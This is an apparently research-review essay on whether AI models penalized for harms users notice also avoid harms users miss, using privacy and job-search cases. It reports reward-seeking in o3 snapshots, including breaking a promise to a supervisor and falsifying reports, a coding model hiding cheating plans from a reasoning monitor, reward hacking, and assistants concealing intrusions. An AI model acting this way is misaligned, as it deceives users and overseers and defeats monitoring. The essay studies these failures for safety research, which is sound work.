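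*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives an example from programming. A model reasons that it could cheat by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, but that a grader would probably catch this, so it solves the problem properly. Anyone who looked only at the code would be satisfied, and couldn't tell what the model might do with a less careful grader.

### A bug outside the raters' screens

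A participant in an online discussion of AI risk imagined a language model that learns to build websites from people's ratings. Its pages display badly on screens of certain sizes, but the raters all have ordinary screens, so they rate the pages well and the model keeps producing the bug. The participant expected this, but doubted that the model would work out that people approved only because they hadn't seen the problem, or that it would try to stop anyone from finding out. That would take foresight and an understanding of its own situation, which the participant did not expect training on ratings to produce by accident.

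Another participant answered that developers will want AI to do increasingly ambitious tasks, and understanding its own situation will help it do them. People already behave like this at work, as when programmers who seem to be meeting their targets sometimes cut corners that nobody discovers until later, if ever.

Both could be right about different models. But the bug is still a concern, because the model harms people with large screens without concealing anything. Meinke makes a similar point with a well-known AI that learned to spin a boat in circles in a racing game because this earned points. The AI had no concept of reward, but it still didn't do what its designers wanted.

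In case A, the assistant might likewise open the therapist's letters only because it habitually opens every folder. Penalties for noticed leaks would correct this only if the model treated opening an unnecessary folder as the same kind of act as telling an employer a secret. People easily make that connection, but a model might not.

### Traits that rise or fall with the reward

Whether a penalty on one kind of behavior changes another depends on how often the two go together. Biologists use the Price equation to describe how selection changes the average of a trait, and researchers have begun to apply it to AI training. In its simplest form, for selection in proportion to reward, it is

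change in average trait = Cov(reward, trait) / average reward

where Cov, the covariance, is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to earn more. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) illustrates this with a small simulated system. The reward depends only on the quality of an action, but the researchers make a second trait more or less common among high-quality actions. Although the trait never appears in the reward, it becomes more common when it accompanies quality and less common when it accompanies poor quality. A trait that no action displays can't change at all.

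The assistant in the earlier example can search every folder, or search only the ones it needs and miss the train ticket one time in fifty. Suppose it opens the private folders in 30% of its searches, and training reinforces each kind of search in proportion to how often it succeeds. That share rises to only about 30.4% after one round, but to about 76% after 100 rounds, although no one rewarded the intrusion itself.

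The same arithmetic can support the optimists' view. Suppose that 10 of an assistant's 100 draft messages contain an obvious leak, which users notice, and 10 contain a subtle one, which they don't. If careless drafting causes both, perhaps 8 of the drafts with an obvious leak also contain a subtle one. If training eliminates the drafts with an obvious leak, 2 of the remaining 90 contain a subtle one, so the rate of subtle leaks falls from 10% to about 2%. If the two kinds of leak are independent, the rate stays at 10%. If they never occur together, because the assistant leaks either clumsily or skillfully, the rate rises to about 11%.

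### From easy answers to good conduct

The older evidence for optimism concerns correct answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had a small model label examples, many of them wrongly, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. The stronger model usually became more accurate than the small one. They measured how much of the gap it closed between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy it could reach if trained on correct labels. When they added a technique that let the stronger model disagree with the small one, GPT-4 closed most of that gap on many language tasks. But when the task was to predict which ChatGPT answers people preferred, models usually closed only about 10% of it.

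Hase and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked whether people could supervise AI on questions too hard for them to label. They found that training models only on easier questions gave 70% to 100% of the benefit of training on hard ones.

Both results support the idea that a model can use what it already knows to go beyond its supervision. But a weak teacher's mistakes are partly random, so a student can do well by ignoring them. Users' failure to notice a hidden search is systematic, because a correct train time looks the same to them whether or not there was one. In both experiments, the stronger model also had nothing to gain from deliberately exploiting the mistakes.

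Newer work tests conduct directly. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) built realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction under pressure. They mixed a small amount of this material into an otherwise ordinary training run at OpenAI and compared the resulting model with one trained for the same amount without it. The model trained with the material did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, whose topics included deception, cheating, harmful advice and health. If each benchmark were a separate coin toss, a result that lopsided would happen less than once in a million tries. The benchmarks overlap, so the real odds are less extreme, but luck is an unlikely explanation.

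In one experiment, the researchers limited the extra material to health conversations, and the model still improved on tests of deception and cheating unrelated to health. When they instead left out health and science, its answers to health questions still improved. The improved model was also harder to corrupt with prompts telling it to play a harmful character, but it followed helpful instructions as readily as before.

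In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the main experiment with openly available models. It worked on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, but the effect was much weaker on two other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for those two, or that the newer models had less room to improve.

This is the best evidence that good conduct can spread from the cases developers train on to cases they don't. But the conduct spreads from one subject to another, and in every benchmark a grader can see the relevant behavior. A model that had become better at recognizing what graders look for would also improve on most of these benchmarks. None of the benchmarks that Jagadeesh and colleagues name measures whether an assistant respects privacy when nobody will check, or whether it leaves out suitable options.

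### Principles that someone wrote down

Developers can also tell a model what they want instead of waiting for users to notice violations. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be responsible with the information and access that people give it, to work carefully even if nobody will check, and not to harm or deceive third parties on a user's behalf. As a test for manipulation, Anthropic adds that something is probably wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable telling a person how it is influencing her, or if it expects her to be upset when she finds out.

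In versions of its Model Spec from 2025, a similar document, OpenAI told its models not to supply private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online, and explained that what counts as private depends partly on context. It also told them never to steer users toward the model's own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts. This second rule comes close to covering case C, the missing vacancy, if the assistant hid the job on purpose, but it has little bearing on an honest search that stopped too soon.

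Documents like Anthropic's constitution address hidden conduct more directly than thumbs-up ratings can, but their effect on it depends on how developers use them. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* explains that Anthropic's constitution is an input to training, not a description of the finished model. Developers take individual principles from it when generating training data. In the method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using a principle, and later uses principles to choose the better of two answers.

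Whoever writes a training example knows everything that happens in it, so the example can include a harm that no user would discover. It can state that the assistant opened the therapist's letters unnecessarily and that the woman never found out, and training can then reward the assistant that left the folder closed. But an AI grader that applies the same principle to a real task and reads only the final answer would miss the harm, as the woman did. Anthropic has said that its character training, which began with Claude 3, relies on researchers closely checking how each trait changes the model's behavior, so that step also depends on what the researchers think to look at.

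### Training on contextual integrity

Some researchers train models directly to respect contextual integrity, so that information stays within the norms of the setting it came from. In 2024, Shao and colleagues introduced PrivacyLens, a test of what AI agents disclose in emails and other actions. GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama-3-70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. Those models are old now, but *It Takes Two* (2026) still describes frontier models as unreliable in deciding what to disclose, so training on large amounts of text about privacy evidently hasn't been enough.

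*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a method that has a model reason about the setting before it writes, then rewards it according to what it disclosed. A simple reward is the share of the necessary facts that a message includes, minus the share of the improper facts it includes. In case B, a reply to the hiring manager might need three facts about when the woman can attend, and must not mention her breakdown. A message that includes all three facts and the breakdown scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as an empty message, while a message with only the three facts scores 1. Training on only about 700 invented examples substantially reduced improper disclosure on PrivacyLens, and the model remained about as useful.

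*It Takes Two* uses a different method. The researchers derive two versions of the model from feedback, one that is good at keeping what the task needs and another that is good at holding back everything else. They then train the model to stay close to both. If the two versions count equally, the ideal compromise gives each possible reply a probability proportional to

√( p_task × p_privacy )

where the two p's are the probabilities that the two versions give it. In case B, suppose the task version gives a warm reply that leaks 64%, a warm reply that doesn't leak 32% and a curt refusal 4%. The privacy version gives them 1%, 50% and 49%. The compromise gives the warm reply without the leak about 65%, more than either version did, and cuts the leak to about 13%. The researchers found that this consistently worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

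The results on PrivacyLens show that a model can apply what it learned about privacy to situations it never trained on, which is a large part of what the optimists predict. But the training examples were marked with the facts that were improper to share, so the reward penalized every leak of those facts. The experiments don't show what a model would learn from users who catch only one leak in three. They also measure only disclosure, so an assistant that read the therapist's letters in case A and told nobody would get a perfect score, as would one that left out the vacancy in case C.

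### When the model follows the grader

An assistant that has learned "do not be caught leaking" must keep track of what its evaluator rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research set out to measure this tendency, which they call reward-seeking. As long as the grader (whatever scores the model's output) rewards what users want, a model that tries to please the grader behaves just like one that tries to help users. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behavior changed.

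They didn't simply put the new belief in the prompt, because the model might not believe it or might suspect a test. Instead they trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the belief was true. One copy of the model learned that the grader likes a certain style of code and users like the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. For any style f, such as double quotation marks instead of single ones, the measure is

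gap = (rate of f when the grader likes f and users don't) − (rate of f when users like f and the grader doesn't)

A positive gap means that the model favors the grader's preferences over the other party's. The test needs these preferences to conflict because a model that learned only what one party liked tended to attribute the same preference to the others. To check the measure, the researchers trained models to please a known party. A model trained to please graders showed a gap of 81 percentage points when graders' preferences conflicted with users'. The check was less successful with a model trained to please users, which still slightly favored the grader on three of four tests.

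They then examined four snapshots from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average, the gap in the grader's favor grew between the early and late snapshots. Contests that didn't involve the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

In a test closer to a betrayed confidence, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then can't finish its task without it. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

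| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that the grader wanted honesty. Someone who had tested only that condition would have concluded that further training had improved the model's character. A second test that pressured the model to falsify reports to a regulator showed a similar pattern. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, gives an example in which a user asks a late snapshot for a random odd number. A stray piece of data suggests that a grader is rewarding even numbers, and the model answers 4.

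These results show that training can make good conduct depend on what the model predicts its grader will reward. They don't show that a released assistant behaves this way, since developers add safety training before release. All the tasks involved code or were built to test honesty under pressure, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested. They add that a model may reason about graders while coding and rely on simpler habits in ordinary chat. The researchers also told the model that the grader rewards misconduct, whereas the user in case A doesn't notice it. None of the tests measured whether an assistant leaked personal information or left out options.

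In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have differed from o3's in ways that matter, but it is a reason not to assume the o3 result holds for all models.

### Whether more varied training helps

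Training on more kinds of visible cases is a natural remedy, but it could backfire. The variety is meant to make narrow tricks fail so that only a general principle works, and pleasing the grader is also a general principle. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, including reward-seeking.

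Suppose a model practices on 10,000 tasks of the same kind. Training has 10,000 chances to reinforce a habit that suits those tasks, and just as many to reinforce working out what the grader wants. If developers spread the 10,000 tasks evenly over 100 kinds, training has only 100 chances to reinforce a habit that suits one kind, but still has 10,000 to reinforce working out what the grader wants.

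*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model. If reasoning about reward is rarer at the start of training, enough extra variety can still make it dominant by the end. When initial rarity and variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the cases where this reasoning becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is roughly a straight line. If the slope were exactly one, reasoning that began ten times rarer would need ten times as much variety to become dominant.

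More variety in training favors general rules over local habits, but it doesn't determine which general rule a model learns. Respecting confidences works in many settings, and so does doing what a user would want if she knew everything. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* cautions that AI systems are far from certain to develop motives like reward-seeking, because better motives can score nearly as well. Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable in that exercise, may help. A model that takes the shortcut is then following instructions, so it is less likely to learn to defy them. Højmark and colleagues regard this as only a partial remedy.

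An assistant that cares about the woman's privacy and one that follows her ratings earn different scores only where the grader makes mistakes. The one that cares about privacy scores slightly lower each time a hidden intrusion would have pleased her. Whether adding more varied cases helps therefore depends heavily on how many of them evaluators misjudge. Adding 1,000 kinds of task in which users can see every violation is much safer than adding 1,000 in which they see only the result. This is an inference from the theory, which van der Weij and colleagues did not test on privacy or on missing options.

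### An experiment that would decide the matter

The most direct test would be to train a model only on violations that evaluators notice, then count how often it commits the same kind of violation without evaluators noticing. Researchers could build a simulated office with email, private files and job sites, and plant the secrets themselves so that they would know about every leak and every unnecessary search. Evaluators would see only what a real user sees.

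The result would mean little without two other models for comparison. One would have no privacy training, and the other would learn from every violation, including the hidden ones. Burns and colleagues' measure of how much of a gap a model closes can be adapted to this:

share recovered = (u_none − u_noticed) / (u_none − u_all)

Each u is a model's rate of unnoticed violations after the training named in the subscript. If the rates were 30%, 18% and 6%, training on noticed violations would have achieved half of the possible improvement. A share near 1 would mean the optimists were right, and a share below zero would mean that penalizing visible violations had made hidden ones more common.

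Researchers would also have to vary whether the model could tell that nobody was checking. If it couldn't tell, "do not leak" and "do not be caught leaking" would both make it cautious, so a low rate of hidden leaks would do little to show which rule it had learned. Using the method of Højmark and colleagues, researchers could train one copy of the model on invented documents in which reviewers read the log of opened files, and another on documents in which they never do. If both copies left the therapist's letters closed equally often, they would not have learned a rule about getting caught.

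No published study appears to have tested this for privacy or for missing options, but some have tested something similar with other kinds of misconduct. When Williams and colleagues filtered out conversations that an AI judge found harmful, their booking assistant switched to a harm that was harder to detect. At OpenAI, Baker and colleagues (2025) penalized a coding model whenever a monitor detected a plan to cheat in the model's written reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still cheated often, but its reasoning no longer revealed the plan. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which training a model not to scheme carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

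These results are discouraging, but misconduct was rewarded in the booking and coding experiments, where the booking assistant got better ratings and the coding model passed its tests. These experiments are a reasonable guide to case B if warmth really does require a leak, and to a version of case A in which opening every folder finds more tickets. They are a much weaker guide to an assistant that gains nothing by opening the letters.

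Case C would need its own version of the experiment. Researchers could plant suitable vacancies on a site that is slow to search, and penalize the assistant only when a user happens to hear from a friend about a job it missed. There is less reason to expect good conduct to extend to hidden cases here than with leaks, because every extra search takes effort that users' ratings don't reward.

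## Giving evaluators more information, more time or expert help

Another approach is to help people notice more violations, since nobody has shown that an assistant trained on the ones people notice will also avoid the ones they miss. Developers still train on human judgments, but they change what evaluators know when they rate. They can ask for the rating later, have another AI point out flaws, pay a few people to investigate thoroughly, or ask the assistant what it did.

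### Rating advice after the outcome

Someone who has just talked to a shopping assistant doesn't yet know whether the product is any good. Her rating depends partly on how well she expects the purchase to go, and the assistant can raise that expectation by exaggerating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, instead collect the rating once the result is known. Letting real customers make bad purchases would be slow and could harm them, so the method simulates the result:

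1. A language model plays a customer, who asks the assistant about three products. Only the assistant can see their features.
2. The customer chooses a product or buys nothing.
3. A "world model" simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the 8K screen she wanted.
4. The simulated customer compares two such episodes, knowing how each turned out.
5. Developers train the assistant on these comparisons in the usual way.

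The world model doesn't have to be very accurate. It can run without being given what the assistant told the customer, and then the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by making false claims.

The researchers scored customers' true benefit. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when a suitable product cost $1,000 scored 0.67. After one small model trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction averaged 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their true benefit averaged −0.71. After it trained on ratings given with hindsight, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the benefit was 0.18. When the small model itself simulated the outcomes, the benefit was still 0.12.

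The researchers then had 200 people shop with help from another small model, trained in one of the two ways. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and could then return the purchase.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
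| True benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have thought the two assistants equally good. The study is strong evidence that hindsight can expose false claims, though all the training feedback came from simulated people, and real people only tested the assistants. The shop is also an easy setting, because each customer has a clear requirement and soon learns whether her purchase meets it.

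Liang and colleagues also work out how much a longer wait helps. Suppose each week's consequences count γ times as much as the previous week's, and their value always lies between r_min and r_max. Ignoring everything after week N then distorts the comparison between two courses of events by at most

γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9 and the weekly values lie between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 for an immediate rating, 5.9 after four weeks and about 0.6 after 26. But the evaluator must be able to see what happened in those weeks.

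In case A, the assistant opened a folder of therapist's letters while looking up a train time. This left nothing for her to see, so waiting half a year wouldn't change her rating. A simulation could show her that the assistant had opened the letters, but any change in her rating would then come from the disclosure rather than the delay. The developer would also need a log to know when there was something to disclose.

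In case B, the woman knows she lost her interview but, unlike a shopper with a bad television, can't connect the loss to what the assistant wrote about her breakdown. A simulator that read the email and predicted the manager's reaction could make the connection for her.

Developers could also compare the outcomes of different replies. Suppose 60% of plain replies lead to an interview, but only 40% of replies that leak something do. With about 50 replies of each kind, that gap would be twice its standard error, so a developer could detect it even if no user had traced her loss to the leak. If the leak lowered the rate only to 58%, the developer would need about 4,800 replies of each kind for the same confidence.

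Case C, in which the assistant left a suitable vacancy off a shortlist, is harder. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so those who wrongly believed that nothing suited them never found out. The woman in case C is in the same position, because she can't see how the job she didn't apply for would have turned out.

### Asking real users again later

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how people's ratings of chatbot answers change after real delays. Their browser extension asks a user to rate an answer. When the user later opens an email on the same topic with similar wording, it shows the original exchange and asks for a new rating. Over two weeks, eight people gave 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating in 40 pairs, lowering it in 32. One participant had relied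 on ChatGPT to confidently email colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy had been repealed.

This is a useful demonstration, but the statistics are weak. Only one of the five measures, trust, changed significantly (p = 0.045), and that change would no longer be significant after the usual correction for testing five measures. The researchers also didn't train a model on the ratings.

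Showing people the old exchange might help in case B. If the email about a changed schedule prompted the woman to reread the assistant's reply, she might notice the sentence about her breakdown. But she would get no email about a vacancy she never heard of, so she would have no such prompt to reread the reply.

In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) train on what users do later. They warn that training directly on long-term outcomes often fails or leads to reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted. They therefore predict several user behaviors that occur more often than those outcomes, over different periods, and train on a weighted combination of them. In a live test, this kept more users coming back and increased signs of therapeutic progress.

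Retention is a poor measure of unnoticed harm, since a user who doesn't know that her assistant reads her letters won't leave because of it. *Position* (2026), which argues for designing AI models around users' well-being, proposes measuring regret and progress toward goals instead. It also calls for separate limits on harm to other people, because developers mostly can't see those effects when they optimize for the user's satisfaction.

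### Critics that point out flaws

An evaluator may not need to wait if someone shows her what she missed. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues gave raters AI-written criticisms of the answers they were judging. With this help, the raters found more flaws of every severity, especially minor ones, and gave the answers lower ratings.

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT, a language model that criticizes code, at OpenAI. They paid contractors to put subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and describe each one, which made it easier to judge whether a criticism had identified the real problem. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors who typically spent 50 minutes on a review, but it also reported more nonexistent bugs and trivial problems. Contractors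 who worked with CriticGPT were about as thorough as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic flagged an answer, a second contractor who read the criticism found a serious problem 24% of the time. Without criticisms, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that poorly 6% of the time. Part of this difference may be because the 24% figure covers only answers the critic flagged. McAleese and colleagues assumed that better reviews would produce a better assistant, but did not test this by training one.

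Detection also improved in other tests. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), with AI help, the majority of three raters found 77% of the problems in answers, compared with 60% without it. In *ACT as Human* (2025), AI critics looked for wrong labels in six datasets. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 2,805 of about 50,000 images, while random checking wrongly flagged 4,866. Across the datasets, false alarms still made up roughly 5% to 15% of all items.

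People also have to catch the AI's mistakes. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI that judges teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of them and objected to 10% of the correct output. They changed few of their own ratings, 21% when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right.

Such false alarms are a bigger problem when the harm is rare. Suppose email reviewers were as accurate as these experts, and 50 of 1,000 emails leaked a secret. The reviewers would catch 22 leaks and wrongly object to 95 harmless emails. If only 10 of the emails leaked a secret, they would catch about 4 and wrongly object to 99. An assistant trained on those objections might learn to write bland emails rather than to keep secrets.

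### Evidence works better than verdicts

How an AI presents its help also matters. At Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people did better, by 71.3% to 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy by

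(280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when people could also see the AI's search results and quotations from its sources.

Showing people evidence alone made them more accurate when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict was worse, because people were then less accurate than unaided people when the AI was wrong, although they were more accurate when it was right. As raters gained practice, their accuracy without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence then stopped helping, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

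More evidence helps evaluators only if they know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised a coding agent on tasks with defects that produced no visible error. In 23 instances, they made only general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its code. Some people missed the defect even after seeing evidence that revealed it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar study of 36 people, in which participants felt confident while missing such defects.

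In case B, a critic can quote the sentence about the breakdown and let the woman decide whether she minds the manager knowing. In case A, the critic would need a list of the folders the assistant opened to flag the therapist's letters. It might also flag a medical folder that the assistant had to open to find a hospital appointment.

In case C, a critic would need to look outside the answer, as DeepMind's fact-checker does. If it searched other job sites and showed her the suitable vacancies it found, she could judge the omission herself.

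### A few informed judgments among many cheap ones

Investigating every shortlist this way would cost too much, so developers must decide how many careful judgments to buy. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this choice using questions with two possible answers. A small model supplied cheap labels, which were often wrong, and the datasets supplied correct ones. The researchers priced a correct label at $1 and a cheap one at $0.10.

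For each budget, the researchers tried many ways of dividing the money between correct labels and cheap ones, with one correct label costing as much as ten cheap ones. They trained a larger model on the cheap labels, then on the correct ones, and judged the best mix to be the one that gave the highest accuracy on new questions.

| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
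| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

On a small budget, ten cheap labels improve the model more than one correct label. Once the model has learned what it can from cheap labels, correct ones are a better use of money. At $257, the best mix is roughly 1,220 cheap labels and 135 correct ones.

For unnoticed harms, users' ratings would be the cheap labels, and thorough investigations would provide the correct ones. If 900 users approve of a kind of reply that leaks and 100 investigators reject it, pooling their votes gives 90% approval. Training on the users' ratings first and the investigators' judgments last gives those judgments a better chance of correcting what the model learned from users.

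Mallen and Belrose also tried spending the money for correct labels on the questions where the model was least certain, which sometimes helped. This method could miss hidden leaks. A model trained on users' ratings would predict with high confidence that people like a warm reply, whether or not it leaks, so the method wouldn't select that reply for investigation.

Choosing replies at random avoids this problem but may miss rare harms. If one reply in 100 leaks, there is a 26% chance that 135 randomly chosen replies include no leaks. A developer would have to investigate 299 replies to have a 95% chance of including at least one leak. Finding the best mix also requires a set of test cases whose hidden harms are already known.

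Some investigations take more work than others. In case A, a reviewer could compare the names of the opened folders with the request, without reading the letters herself. In case B, she would need to know what the woman had said in confidence, and in case C she would have to search for jobs. The experiments used ordinary language tasks with known answers, so their dollar figures wouldn't apply here, but the method for finding the best mix would.

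### Asking the assistant what it knows

In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to train an AI system to report what it knows, including facts its developers can't observe. An assistant that did this reliably could tell the woman in case A that it had opened her letters.

The difficulty is that developers can reward only answers they believe. Friedl and colleagues contrast an honest system with an "evaluation simulator", which reports the evaluator's beliefs instead of its own:

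honest answer = the y that maximizes P_system(y | what the system observed)

evaluation simulator's answer = the y that maximizes P_evaluator(y | what the evaluator observed)

Suppose the woman asks whether the assistant opened anything it didn't need. The honest answer is yes. But if she thinks there is only a 10% chance that it did, the evaluation simulator answers no, and she rates that answer as correct.

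The proof by Friedl and colleagues that even correct feedback can't guarantee an honest system may not apply to methods that examine a model's internal workings as well as its behavior. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes several such methods. Simple classifiers called probes have recovered correct answers from a model's internal activity even when its written answers were wrong. Other researchers train a separate model to translate that activity into words, while *Split Personality Training* trains a second persona inside the model to report information stored in the model.

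*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a different approach, in which developers tell the model during training how capable its evaluator is and vary this from case to case. Once the model is in use, they tell it to act as if an ideal evaluator were judging. The idea suits case A, since an ideal evaluator would know about the letters. But if even the best evaluator in training never saw which folders the assistant opened, the feedback wouldn't determine how the model should behave for an evaluator who did see this.

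Good evidence shows that models often contain knowledge missing from their answers, but as of 2026 no method guarantees that their answers will include it. To check a method, researchers also need cases where they already know the truth.

A log shows a developer which folders the assistant opened, so asking the assistant is more useful for things a log may not show, such as whether it left out the vacancy in case C to favor an advertiser. If it searched in good faith and never found the vacancy, it could honestly but wrongly say that it had left out nothing suitable, and only another search would correct the mistake. In case B, the assistant could report that it had mentioned the breakdown, but could only guess why the manager canceled.

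### When informed people disagree

Even people who know exactly what the assistant did in case A may disagree about whether it was wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' privacy experiment, some participants still saw no harm in a leak after learning about it.

A preference model turns this disagreement into a number. Suppose 60% of informed reviewers prefer an assistant that leaves the letters closed. Its score should then be higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, under the standard formula. If 95% preferred it, the difference would be about 2.94. The 60% split gives the same difference whether everyone has a slight preference or a majority strongly believes the search was wrong. In either case, a small gain in finding train tickets could outweigh the objection.

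More reviewers would make the 60% figure more precise, but they wouldn't settle who is right. A developer could instead let each user decide which folders her assistant may open. That might settle case A for the woman, but a friend whose private letters she also keeps there would still have no say.

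## Audits and monitoring that look for harms users miss

Letting a user choose which folders her assistant may open protects her only if she thinks to change the setting. A developer can also look for harm without waiting for her to act, by having AI judges read conversations, comparing what different people receive, or checking records of what an assistant opened and sent.

### Conversations that turn sour

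*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it. The models first looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. They then checked whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, quoted the evidence and grouped similar problems together.

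Conversations with a falling mood were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's Model Spec. Users had pointed out some of these problems themselves. One had asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms and complained when it deleted all their data. Other problems showed only in the user's tone, and in some cases users apparently couldn't have perceived the problem at all. The judges also found harm to other people. In one conversation, ChatGPT had helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry, and the conversation was found only because the user became anxious about her reply.

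OpenAI tested the judges on a mixture of real conversations and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior. GPT-5 did better than the older model o3, and o3 did better than o1, both at finding real problems without false alarms and at rating their severity. Sheahan expects detection to keep improving as models do. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are also becoming harder to monitor, so the judges may not improve fast enough to keep up.

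The search's main limitation is that it starts from a user's reaction. In case A, the woman got the right train time and was pleased, so the judges would never read her conversation. They would probably skip case C too, because the user in that case liked her shortlist.

Suppose mood falls in 5% of conversations, and these are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation. They would then account for only about 10% of conversations with violations, and the judges would never read the other 90%. OpenAI hasn't published the real share. Starting from mood is a sensible way to use a limited number of judges, but it can't show how common violations are. A random sample could, as long as the violations are visible in the text. The one in case A isn't, because the text shows only a correct train time.

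### A duty to know

Some harms don't show up in any single conversation, so developers also need aggregate monitoring, which searches many interactions for patterns that no single user could see. Lange argues that developers owe their users this monitoring. Trustees and other fiduciaries have a duty of care, which includes finding out what they need to know. A fiduciary who could have learned of a problem and didn't has breached this duty, even if her decisions turned out well. By the same reasoning, a developer that could detect a slowly growing harm but doesn't look for it has wronged its users, even if no one was hurt.

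If Lange is right, a developer can't defend itself by pointing out that nobody complained. It could still object that monitoring costs too much, since fiduciary law expects only reasonable inquiry. Lange would have outsiders check that claim. They would need commercial independence from the developer, access to its monitoring systems and cost estimates, and the authority to publish their findings.

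The argument applies only if developers are fiduciaries. Legal scholars have disputed similar proposals for online platforms, partly because the platforms' business models conflict with such a duty. Lange limits the claim to assistants that people rely on over a long period, which would include one that has handled a woman's email and job search for months. Even then, the developer owes the duty only to its users, so if the secret in case B had been her sister's, the sister could not appeal to it.

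Lange also concedes that detecting harms users miss requires a developer to build the capacity to observe users more closely, which gives it more power over them. In case A, a monitor checking whether the assistant needed the therapist's letters might end up reading them too.

This seems to offer developers an excuse, because they could choose a design that hides harms and cite privacy. Lange answers that a design chosen to protect privacy legitimately limits what the duty requires, while one chosen to avoid finding out about harms breaches it. Written protocols are supposed to make the developer's reasons reviewable, but this is fairly weak protection, because a company can have both reasons for the same design and write down only privacy.

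Privacy-preserving analysis can help developers find some of the harms that users miss. In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues used a tool called Clio to read summaries of groups of similar conversations instead of the conversations themselves. From such a summary, a developer could learn that assistants keep mentioning users' health to employers, without learning who the users are. But privacy restrictions also limited the researchers to single transcripts, so they couldn't follow a user over several months, and many of the harms that worry Lange take that long to develop.

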